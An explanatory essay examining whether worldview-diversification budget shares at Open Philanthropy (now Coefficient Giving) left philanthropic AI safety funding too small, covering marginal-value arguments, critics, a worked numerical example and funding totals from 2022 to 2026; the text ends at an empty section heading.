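# Whether worldview budget caps have left AI safety underfunded

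## Worldview budgets and the funders behind AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, accidents or a loss of human control. AI companies and governments fund some of this work. Philanthropists also fund research at universities and non-profit laboratories, policy analysis, and training for people who want to enter the field. Here, "AI safety funding" means only the philanthropic funding.

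The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. Since 2016 the organisation has practised "worldview diversification", which means giving substantial money to each of several rival views of what matters instead of putting every dollar where it would do the most good by a single estimate. Critics argue that this division left AI safety with less funding than the value of additional grants justified. Testing that claim requires defining some terms, partly because people use "underfunded" in at least three senses.

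### What the money buys, and why one funder dominates

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the grants into three categories: visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do. One grant, to Percy Liang at Stanford University, paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now run on leading models before release. The safeguards category includes Redwood Research, a laboratory that designs protocols meant to hold even if an AI system tries to subvert them. Capacity means supporting people through scholarships, introductory courses, and programmes such as MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors.

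Open Philanthropy came to dominate this giving because it had a very large fortune behind it and started early. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists were then thinking seriously about the subject. The early grants were small. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students, which later became MATS. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each.

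Other donors have since arrived, but the imbalance remains. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory last updated in November 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is listed twice. Even so, when one donor supplies this much of a field's money, that donor's internal budgeting rules come close to determining the field's size.

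### Chickens, people and the 2016 post

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the first full statement of the rules in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern morality, matters of fact, or how to reason when the evidence is thin.

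His main example compares helping chickens with helping people. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. A donor who values a hen-year as much as a human year should then think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the malaria charity. A donor who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen-year should still think them 100 times as good. But a donor who thinks chickens have no moral weight should think the campaigns worthless. A better count of hens would not settle this disagreement, and it would be a strange coincidence if the campaigns and the malaria charity turned out to be about equally good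 per dollar.

The choice between helping people alive now and people not yet born is similar, and AI safety falls mostly under this second choice. Someone who gives full weight to future generations may conclude that a tiny cut in the risk of human extinction is worth more than anything else money can buy, while someone who distrusts arguments about the far future will fund malaria nets instead. But the division isn't exact, because a large enough risk of catastrophe within a few decades would justify spending on AI safety even if only people alive now counted.

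Karnofsky had moral reasons for not putting a donor's whole budget into the worldview that seems best, but his expected-value argument rests on diminishing returns. For a cause like AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good at the relevant margin. If there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5X good in the best one and X in each of the others, then putting the whole budget into the best one does 2 × 5X, or 10X. Splitting it evenly does 5X + 9X, or 14X.

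By the same calculation, if the best worldview is k times as good as the others, concentration yields 2kX and the even split yields (k + 9)X, so concentration beats the even split once k passes nine. Karnofsky accepted that his argument fails for anyone who thinks one worldview offers opportunities orders of magnitude better than the rest, as some advocates of AI safety do.

The even split is also not the best available division. If the ten-for-two ratio held at every scale, good would grow roughly as the 0.3 power of money. Under an even split, the next dollar in the best worldview would then do five times as much good as the next dollar anywhere else. A donor could do more good by moving money toward the best worldview until the next dollar did equal good everywhere, which economists call equalising marginal returns. On these numbers, the best worldview would end up with ten nineteenths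 of the budget, about 53%, and each of the others with about 5%. The total would rise to roughly 15.7X. The critics grant that AI safety should not get everything, but say it got less than the share this method would give it.

In 2016 there would have been little basis for saying that budget caps left AI safety underfunded. Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns fell steeply or the money would clearly do more elsewhere. It roughly compared grants with direct cash transfers to poor people, and Karnofsky wrote that it had enough resources to make every grant that met its standards. He also thought that tens of millions of dollars a year would be enough to fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk for the next decade or so. By 2024 money was tighter. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending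 its founders needed to reach to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. After that, more money for one worldview was more likely to mean less for another.

### Separate pots, separate standards

The 2018 update made the division explicit. Open Philanthropy said it would probably divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own criteria, and it named three leading worldviews: one focused on the long-term future, one on people in the nearer term, and one on people and animals in the nearer term. It also gave up its single benchmark, so a grant now had to beat only the last dollar spent from its own bucket. An AI safety grant, for example, would compete with the weakest biosecurity grant the same bucket would otherwise fund, not with malaria nets.

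Open Philanthropy expected the long-term buckets together to receive more than half of its capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", in practice the charities GiveWell recommends. Open Philanthropy called these figures tentative, and Good Ventures' funders kept the final decision. Since the plan gave long-term causes the largest share, the critics cannot mean that the framework was designed to deprive those causes of money.

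GiveWell's allocation for 2017 shows how such a budget works. Open Philanthropy split the 10% in two, tied one half to each year's giving, and let GiveWell suggest how fast to spend the other half. It then checked that the total was not too large an increase from the year before and rounded it to $75 million. GiveWell noted that the size of its charities' funding gaps had not determined the amount.

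The 2018 framework allowed opportunities to change each worldview's share. Open Philanthropy imagined the worldviews as parties to a bargain, under which long-term causes would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out higher than expected. It also wanted stable yearly budgets for its specialist staff, with major changes spread over several years. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, this gradual approach could hold spending down even if the long-run share was generous. A share is a cap only if the funder refuses all grants above it, however valuable, and Open Philanthropy did not commit to that in the 2018 text.

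The approach has continued under the new name. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, and the organisation divides money among them mainly by how credible it finds each one, accepting that it will not maximise good by any single standard. Berger's 2026 letter describes a habit of equalising marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and admits to "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The word "sometimes" matters because the critics would have no case if Coefficient Giving always equalised returns across worldviews, whereas a gap between worldviews could open and persist if it equalised returns only within each one.

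### Marginal value, bars, binding limits and gaps

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average dollar. MATS admits 4 to 7% of its applicants, so money for one more place would fund the best applicant it now rejects, who may be weaker or stronger than the average fellow.

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. If the bar is ten units of good per dollar, the funder will reject a grant expected to produce eight.

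A budget cap is binding if it changes how much a team spends. A $100 million cap does not bind a team that can find only $60 million of grants above its bar. Sometimes a team has too few staff to spend the budget it already has, so a larger one would not help. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year.

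A funding gap is the total value of grants that clear a stated bar but go unmade for lack of money. If three proposals of $2 million each clear the bar and the funder has $4 million left, the gap is $2 million. A funder can widen the gap on paper by lowering the bar.

### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People often call AI safety underfunded because it receives less than the danger seems to deserve. Open Philanthropy used the word this way in October 2025, when it estimated that climate philanthropy totaled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. The comparison is a fair reason to look more closely at the field, but it doesn't show what another dollar would buy, because there can be a shortage of people who know what to do about even a grave danger.

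"Underfunded" can also mean a funding gap, where good grantees could use more money than they get. Funders' budget shares need not be the cause. Open Philanthropy wrote in the same post that Good Ventures chose not to pursue some outstanding opportunities, and that some policy groups needed identifiably conservative or European donors. A bigger AI budget at Good Ventures would not have helped those groups.

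In the strictest sense, a field is underfunded when it gets less than it would if donors equalised marginal value across causes. A field can have a funding gap without being underfunded in this sense. Suppose AI safety groups have $50 million of good projects without funding, while malaria charities have $500 million of better ones. AI safety then has a funding gap, but a donor who equalises marginal value will still send the next dollar to malaria.

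The claim about caps needs this strict sense. A cap is a decision about how to divide money between causes, so the complaint against it must be that a different division would have done more good. Neither the size of the danger nor a list of unfunded proposals can establish that without a comparison with what the money did elsewhere. The claim holds for a given period only if all four of these conditions held in it:

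1. The cap was binding. Open Philanthropy, or Coefficient Giving after it, must have turned down AI safety grants that it would have made with a larger share. If the obstacle was staff time, a lack of good proposals, or Good Ventures' own preferences about whom to fund, a larger share would have changed little.

2. The extra AI dollar was worth more than the dollar it displaced. That other dollar might have bought malaria nets or cage-free reforms, or an AI safety grant in a later year. Comparing across worldviews also requires a common scale, which the framework's defenders doubt exists.

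3. The field could have used the money. A sum that looks valuable at the margin can lose most of its value if it arrives faster than organisations can hire researchers and managers to spend it well.

4. Nobody else supplied it. If other donors would have paid for the same work at about the same time, the cap changed whose money the grantees received and left the amount of AI safety work roughly as it was.

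## The argument that fixed shares held AI safety back

Few critics have argued that Open Philanthropy set aside too little for AI safety and too much for other causes. Since 2022, critics have more often said that funders spent too slowly, that good AI safety groups lacked money, or that the money went to the wrong groups. Any of these complaints could be true even if the split between causes was right. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere 2023) gives the fullest recent version of the economic argument against fixed shares, but it takes no position on whether they left AI safety underfunded.

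### Critics of the split

The complaint about the split predates 2022. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should choose causes, made a version of it when AI safety research received less than $10 million a year and Open Philanthropy could afford to give away roughly $200 million a year in total. He objected to its grants for criminal justice and land use, which he thought did far less good per dollar than its grants for farm animals or global catastrophic risks. He agreed that diminishing returns can justify spreading money across causes, but thought AI safety and biosecurity could probably absorb the whole $200 million without much loss of value. That was optimistic about AI safety, which would have had to grow many times over. Dickens conceded that returns there might fall because the field was so small.

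Dickens also rejected hedging. He argued that it makes no sense for a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation to fund a weaker cause just to be sure of achieving something. He was more sympathetic to a donor who is 90% sure that all generations matter equally and 10% sure that only the present one does. That donor might split the money in those proportions and allow trades between the two views, but the less likely view would still get only a small share. He advised big donors to choose a few causes, perhaps only one. Besides AI safety, he favored animal advocacy, which he thought should get $100 million a year before criminal justice got anything.

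The clearest attack on the split since 2022 came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its planned 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dalva called it a bad decision because he expected donations over the next ten years to do much more good in AI, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology or new farming technology than in global health. Dalva gave no figures, and AI was only one of the five preferred causes.

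Another forum user replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than $1 billion to give away, because Moskovitz's investments had grown and the funder expected money from people at the AI company Anthropic. The GiveWell commitment might therefore take little money from other causes. Dalva admitted to some "sticker shock" and said the decision was much less objectionable if the money wasn't coming out of other causes. Someone then linked to a post in which Moskovitz confirmed that budgets were rising in every category.

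The reply is weaker than it looks. A dollar that goes to malaria nets in 2026 can't go to AI safety in 2027, so the two causes compete unless the funder expects to run out of good AI grants before it runs out of money. Some evidence also suggests that the extra health money does less good than earlier health money did. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post by someone who works in global health, reports that Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar in 2026, from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six. This evidence helps Dalva's case only if the weakest AI safety grants didn't lose as much value over the same months.

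Dalva also asked whether Coefficient Giving publishes how it divides its money among worldviews. Another user had noted that the organisation now lists only selected grants on its website. The lack of public figures may be one reason so few people have criticised the split in detail.

Some critics of the split want the money to go to causes other than AI safety. Under Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, which it posted on the forum in 2024, a commenter compared chicken welfare campaigns with the standard that Open Philanthropy applied to its health grants. The commenter put that standard at 0.02 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per dollar, or one year of healthy life for every $50, and estimated that the chicken campaigns achieved the equivalent of 13.6 DALYs per dollar, 680 times as much. Many people would reject that estimate because it depends on how much weight a chicken's suffering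 gets. But someone who accepts it and wants equal marginal value across causes would start by moving money to chicken welfare, and AI safety might gain nothing.

### Critics of the pace

A funder can also hold a field back by spending too slowly. If half of a fortune is set aside for AI safety but the funder pays out only 2% a year, raising AI safety's share is not the obvious remedy.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model how to spread spending over time before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A single funder holds all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend and how much to invest. Spending buys either research, such as technical knowledge and skilled researchers, or influence over the people building AGI. Together these determine how prepared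 the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the best plan has to do well on average across many possible dates.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. In their model, the best spending rate for the rest of the decade averaged between 5% and 35%, depending on how soon AGI was likely to arrive and how hard it was to make safe. On the model's starting budget of $4 billion, that comes to between $200 million and $1.4 billion a year.

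The loss from slow spending varied just as widely. Cook and Corlouer compared the best plan with spending a constant 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence. With a problem of medium difficulty and a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, the best plan did at least 39% better. With a hard problem and a 50% chance by 2050, it did at least 1.55% better. So the case for spending faster depends mostly on a forecast. The researchers also warned that their model represents research by outsiders poorly and keeps the rate of diminishing returns fixed over time.

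*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best spending rate is lower and never passes 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. The post tentatively supports faster spending if its model is correct, but adds that the model is not correct.

Cook and Corlouer's model starts with money already reserved for AI, so it can't show whether AI's share was too small. They did vary the starting sum, which they thought useful for organisations that hadn't yet fixed a budget for each cause. Half the money gave 69% of the original chance of success, and 50% more money raised the original chance by 22%. Ten times the money multiplied it by 2.1, which is close to Karnofsky's 2016 guess that ten times as much money would do about twice as much good. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because Cook and Corlouer also had to guess their inputs.

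In 2024 a commenter on the same review of 2023 made the complaint to Open Philanthropy directly, calling its plans for AI "wildly conservative". The commenter estimated that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, less than 1% of the more than $20 billion it could eventually give away. Many people who had thought hard about the subject expected transformative AI within ten years, and AI often accounted for more than half of estimated existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The commenter doubted that there was a shortage of good ways to spend $300 million a year, which would still be under 2% of what Open Philanthropy could give away.

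Open Philanthropy's figures suggest that this complaint was mostly about the pace of spending. Its giving across all causes had recently passed $750 million a year, or nearly 4% of the $20 billion fortune. AI risk received up to a fifth of that giving, or less than 1% of the fortune. Even if every grant that year had gone to AI, they would have totaled under 4% of the fortune. Open Philanthropy could have doubled its spending on every cause, including AI, without changing the split.

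An Open Philanthropy employee answered that the main obstacle, at least for now, was a shortage of grantmaking staff. Another commenter pointed out that the staff could give away more money per hour of work. Grantmaking has since sped up considerably. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in 2024 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026.

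### Critics who want more money, or different grants

Others say only that AI safety groups could use more money than they get. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), a guide for donors, draws on Zvi's three rounds of advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds AI safety. Zvi struggled to find applications worth supporting in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support. Zvi doesn't blame Open Philanthropy's budget shares for the shortfall. But if the opportunities improved that much in four years, any share that suited 2021 would probably have been too small by 2025.

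Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, agrees that good opportunities remain. It tells other donors that it can usually recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety dollar, partly because Good Ventures passes over some strong grants for reasons other than cost.

Many of the sharpest complaints are about who gets the money. *Criticism Thread*, a forum post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, observes that the groups with substantial funding for technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. It argues that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for getting a grant, and that a single grantmaker could block work that respected researchers admired. It proposes spreading decisions among many "regrantors", who would each get a sum to give away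 as they see fit. A commenter replied that researchers move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there, and suspected that the regrantors would mostly be people who already received grants.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, made a different criticism in a 2025 podcast. He believes Open Philanthropy has been stifled by its main funder's concern for public relations, according to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025). If he is right, some AI safety work would go unfunded no matter how large the AI budget was.

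Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, noticed this kind of criticism too. In his forum posts, *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that he kept meeting misconceptions about what its catastrophic-risk team funded and why. He argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument played a small part. Someone who disagrees with him will think the money is badly spent even if there is enough of it.

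By late 2026 the argument had moved on to how to spend a much larger sum. The Counterfactual, a blog, notes that the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in shares and that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. It argues that expanding existing fellowships and research groups will not be enough. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), published in November after Anthropic went public, begins by asking how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and other donors have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit most of the field's funding at once. Neither piece starts from how Coefficient Giving divides its money among causes.

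### Why a fixed share can waste money

The strict claim rests on the rule of equalising marginal returns. Suppose a funder has a total budget B, and gives x to AI safety and B − x to health. Let A(x) be the good that the AI money does and H(B − x) the good that the health money does. Moving one dollar from health to AI adds A′(x), the marginal value of AI money, and takes away H′(B − x), the marginal value of health money. The best split is therefore the one at which

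A′(x) = H′(B − x).

A fixed share s sets x at sB regardless of the two marginal values. The funder might choose a share that makes them equal one year, but that share will stop being right when opportunities in either cause change.

The rule assumes that returns diminish from the start in both causes, which is not always true of Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve. If small sums achieve almost nothing and large sums achieve a great deal, the split that equalizes marginal values can be the worst one possible. The funder should then either give enough to reach the steep part of the curve or give nothing for now.

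Sempere shows how fixed yearly budgets can make a funder's choices inconsistent over time. In his example, a funder supports two causes, green and red. In the first year, it chooses 10 units of green over 2 of red, and 3 units of red over 5 of green, which implies that one unit of green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of red. The next year, the opportunities in green are worse and those in red are better, but the budgets stay the same. The funder therefore makes green grants that it would have refused a year earlier, and refuses red grants that it would have made. These choices imply an exchange rate that contradicts the first one.

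The funder could have done more good in both causes. Suppose that in the first year the next $1 million would do 3 units of good in AI safety or 2 in health, and in the second year 1 in AI safety or 4 in health. Each cause has its own unit. If the funder moves $1 million from health to AI safety in the first year and moves it back in the second, AI safety gains 3 units and loses 1, while health loses 2 and gains 4. Both end up 2 units ahead, without the funder having to decide how many units of health a unit of AI safety is worth.

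Sempere's argument is limited in two ways as a case for giving AI safety more money. First, a cause that can save doesn't need a loan, because it can hold money back in a year with weak grant opportunities and spend it in a better one. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed this, since each bucket could set aside capital for later grants. Second, repaid loans change when each cause spends, but not how much it gets in the end. Sempere himself says that Open Philanthropy's scheme is probably more sophisticated than the one he analysed, and that he knows little about how it works.

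Open Philanthropy had also proposed an exception to fixed shares, which it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, money should move from one worldview to another if it would do an unusually large amount of good there and the loss to the first would be modest and ordinary. Someone who thinks AI safety was that kind of opportunity after 2022 can appeal to Open Philanthropy's own principle. Sempere finds the exception inelegant and would rather estimate the relative value of the causes directly.

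### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a funder has 100 units of money, caps AI safety at 20 and gives 80 to health. Measured on a common scale, x units of money do 40 ln(x) of good in AI safety and 60 ln(x) in health, where ln is the natural logarithm. Returns diminish in both causes, because each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good.

The marginal value of AI money is 40/x, or 2 when x is 20. The marginal value of health money is 60/80, or 0.75. Moving one unit of money from health to AI would therefore gain about 1.2 units of good. The two marginal values are equal, at 1 each, when AI gets 40 and health gets 60. Compared with that split, the cap loses

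40 ln(40/20) + 60 ln(60/80) = 27.7 − 17.3 ≈ 10.5.

The loss is equivalent to about a tenth of the budget. A funder who divided 90 units in the best way would do as much good as this one does with 100.

The loss depends heavily on the circumstances. The last column of the table shows how much the funder would gain by lifting the cap and choosing the best possible split.

| Situation | AI money from all donors | Value of the next unit, AI | Value of the next unit, health | Gain from lifting the cap |
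|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, no other limits | 20 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 10.5 |
| AI groups can use only 25 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| Outside donors add 20 to AI | 40 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Staff can place only 12 in AI | 12 | 3.33 | 0.75 | 0 |

If AI groups can use only 25 units, the funder can move 5 instead of 20. That still recovers nearly half of the loss, because the first units moved are the most valuable. So a cap could still have hurt a field with limited room for more money, though by less than the gap in marginal values suggests.

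Outside money makes a bigger difference. If other donors give 20, this funder's best AI budget is 28, and keeping to its cap of 20 loses only about 1 unit of good. If they gave 33, the two marginal values would be equal and the cap would do no harm. The funder's own share would be just as small as before, so critics can't judge a cap from one funder's budget alone.

The staff limit is the easiest case to misread because, from the outside, it looks much like a binding cap. In both cases, good proposals go without money. The next unit of AI money is worth 3.33, more than in any other row, but 8 of the 20 units already sit unspent, so a higher cap would only add to the idle money. Hiring enough people to place all 20 would gain about 20 units of good if the idle money would otherwise do nothing. That is nearly twice the loss from the cap in the first row.

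### The disputed common unit

The example assumes that a unit of good in AI safety and a unit of good in health are the same thing. That is the disputed step. Suppose a unit of good in AI safety is worth r units of good in health. With nothing else limiting the grants, the best AI budget out of 100 is then

4000r / (40r + 60).

This gives 40 at r = 1, as before, and about 67 at r = 3. At r = 0.375 it gives exactly 20, so the cap that looked wasteful is optimal, and at any lower value AI safety is overfunded. Someone who counts future generations in full might set r far above 3, and someone who gives no weight to speculative benefits might set it near zero. Better information about AI grants would narrow that range but would not eliminate it.

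Sempere considers letting the worldviews bargain, as parties do in a parliament. They could trade money from year to year or agree on an exchange rate in advance. He dislikes the results because the rate would depend on accidents such as which side negotiated more stubbornly. He suspects that a funder would do better to work out how much it values outcomes in each cause and act on that.

A reply to Sempere, *I can notice that Open Philanthropy’s funding comes from one person*, argues that a single person can hold several worldviews and may have no single coherent scale of value to discover. Worldview diversification would then be a fair approximation of how that person would weigh the options when asked. There would also be no correct r, so no one could calculate how much the cap loses.

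Sempere also concedes that estimates of a grant's value, though fairly advanced in global health, are new in animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, where much of the case for AI safety lies. He recommends paying for better estimates, and guesses that the research would cost less than $10 million, against a fortune in the tens of billions. The price seems reasonable, since improving the use of $750 million a year by only 1% would cover it in under two years. Better estimates would not, however, settle a disagreement about whose lives count.

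Coefficient Giving already applies the rule where its causes can be measured in the same unit. In December 2025 it chose its allocation to GiveWell partly to "roughly equalize GiveWell's bar and ours". Both were funding global health and could measure a grant against a benchmark of good per dollar.

Critics of the cap can partly put AI safety and health grants in a common unit by counting only people alive today, since health charities count them too. They then have to estimate how much an AI safety grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe within those people's lifetimes. People will disagree widely about that as well, but it is a question of fact, and evidence can narrow the disagreement.

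## How much money AI safety received from 2022 to 2026

Nobody keeps official accounts of AI safety funding, so anyone who wants a total has to add up grant databases and funders' announcements, and guess where neither exists. The fullest count for the early years is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 forum post that he updated in January 2025. The widest count for 2025 is Manifund's bulletin, whose summer 2026 edition covers eleven funders. Coefficient Giving has published its own figures, but they start in 2024 and seem to leave out its policy grants.

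AI safety started with very little funding. McAleese cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate of about $9 million for 2017 and an estimate of about $40 million for 2019 from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Funding in 2022 is the hardest to estimate. Part of it came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. McAleese estimates that the fund made about $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August, but warns that this may be too high because some grantees may never have received their money. For Open Philanthropy, there is only indirect evidence. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 and then hardly grew in 2023. Those grants also paid for biosecurity, so they can't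 be used as a figure for AI safety.

### Grants by year and funder

Several smaller funders also supported AI safety alongside Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

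| Year | Funder | AI safety money | Who counted | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $32M | McAleese | Grants announced February to August, whether or not the money arrived |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $46M | McAleese | Public grants that he classed as AI safety |
| 2023 | SFF | $30M | McAleese | Includes Lightspeed Grants, another fund that Tallinn paid for |
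| 2023 | LTFF | $4.3M | McAleese | About two-thirds of all its grants, by his estimate |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $63.6M | McAleese | Public grants that he classed as AI safety |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168M | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2024 | SFF | $13.2M | McAleese | AI part of $19.9M in grants |
| 2024 | LTFF | $4M | McAleese | AI part of $5.4M in grants |
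| 2024 | Others | $7.5M | McAleese | Future of Life Institute, Manifund and small donors, partly estimated |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351M | Coefficient Giving | Same definition as its $168M for 2024 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $400M | Manifund | Public grants from two of its funds |
| 2025 | Longview | $60M | Manifund | Money "directed", as a staff member reported it |
| 2025 | SFF | $35M | Manifund | 89 grants |
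| 2025 | Macroscopic | $30M | Manifund | AI safety only; it also funds other causes |
| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | $10M | Manifund | One research programme, 27 grants |
| 2025 | Manifund | $6M | Manifund | 234 grants |
| 2026, August only | Coefficient Giving | $352M | Coefficient Giving | Commitments, same definition as for 2024 and 2025 |

The three funders McAleese lists for 2023 gave about $80 million in total. His total for 2024 is $111.2 million, of which about $88 million came from philanthropists. The other $22.9 million came from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and a fund that several AI companies announced together. The 2025 rows add up to about $540 million, using Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving. The LTFF and a pooled fund called AISTOF would add a little more, but neither has published what it paid out that year.

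The jump from $88 million to $540 million in one year exaggerates the growth. McAleese didn't list Longview, which directed at most about $30 million in 2024, and counted Open Philanthropy's grants much more narrowly than Manifund did a year later. Coefficient Giving's own figures, which use one definition for both years, slightly more than doubled. They are the most reliable evidence of how fast the money grew, at least for the largest funder.

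Growth then sped up, and in August 2026 alone Coefficient Giving committed as much to this work as in all of 2025. Five months earlier, its chief executive had warned in his annual letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. Other 2026 figures are less complete. Manifund notes that the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June.

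### Why the figures disagree

There are at least four figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024, and most of the disagreement is about what to count. Coefficient Giving puts spending on technical research alone at $46 million, while Berger had put it at roughly $50 million a year earlier. McAleese reached $63.6 million by counting every grant in the public database that he judged to be aimed at risks from advanced AI, including non-technical work. His examples for 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which he describes as working on non-technical problems. The $168 million figure adds security, such as protecting AI models from theft, and field-building, such as training programmes for new researchers.

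Reports that Open Philanthropy spent $46 million or $168 million on AI safety in 2024 can both be right, because the lower figure covers only technical work. McAleese also gives $46 million as the total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023. The match is a coincidence, but it makes it easy to mistake the technical-only figure for 2024 for the full total for 2023.

Estimates also vary with which categories of donor they include. One reader of McAleese's post projected $189 million for 2024, where McAleese later counted $111 million. The reader included $20 million from the UK government and $30 million from AI companies, guessed that Open Philanthropy would give $80 million, and put the Future of Life Institute at $30 million. The institute had received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million on paper in 2021, and the reader assumed it would cash out about $300 million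 and spend that over ten years. McAleese found only about $5 million of announced programmes from the institute for 2024. He left the $665 million out of his series, which seems right, since counting it in 2021 would have made funding appear to collapse afterwards.

Public databases also leave out some grants. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's database generally excludes grants it advises for donors other than Good Ventures, and that those donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. The total was more than $650 million, so their share was around $100 million. Much of it went to causes such as lead poisoning, but any part that went to AI safety is missing from McAleese's count.

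Grants often cover several years, so annual totals depend on whether a grant is counted when it is awarded or as it is paid out. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley. McAleese counts the whole sum in 2021, and he attributes the large yearly changes in Open Philanthropy's totals to grants like this. Counting payments instead would give about $2.2 million in each year from 2021 to 2025. Single grants have since become much larger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. That is more than half of McAleese's 2024 total for Open Philanthropy, but if the grant lasts three years, counting payments would give only $12 million a year.

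Coefficient Giving reports commitments, so its $352 million for August 2026 may include salaries for 2027 and 2028. Commitments are the right measure for comparing funders' decisions, but payments would be better for comparing funding with the number of people working in the field.

The figures for the main donors show a similar mismatch. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in calendar 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, so roughly $800 million should have come from Good Ventures. Different accounting years probably explain part of the difference, and the gap between promising money and paying it may explain more.

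Double counting is the smallest source of error in these totals. About 40% of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave it $3.1 million in 2023. Anyone who adds both funders' grants counts that money twice unless they subtract it, as McAleese did. The error would have been about 4% of the 2023 total. Manifund says the overlaps in its table barely change the overall picture. By contrast, including or excluding security and field-building changed Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure by more than $100 million.

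### From $157 million to $400 million

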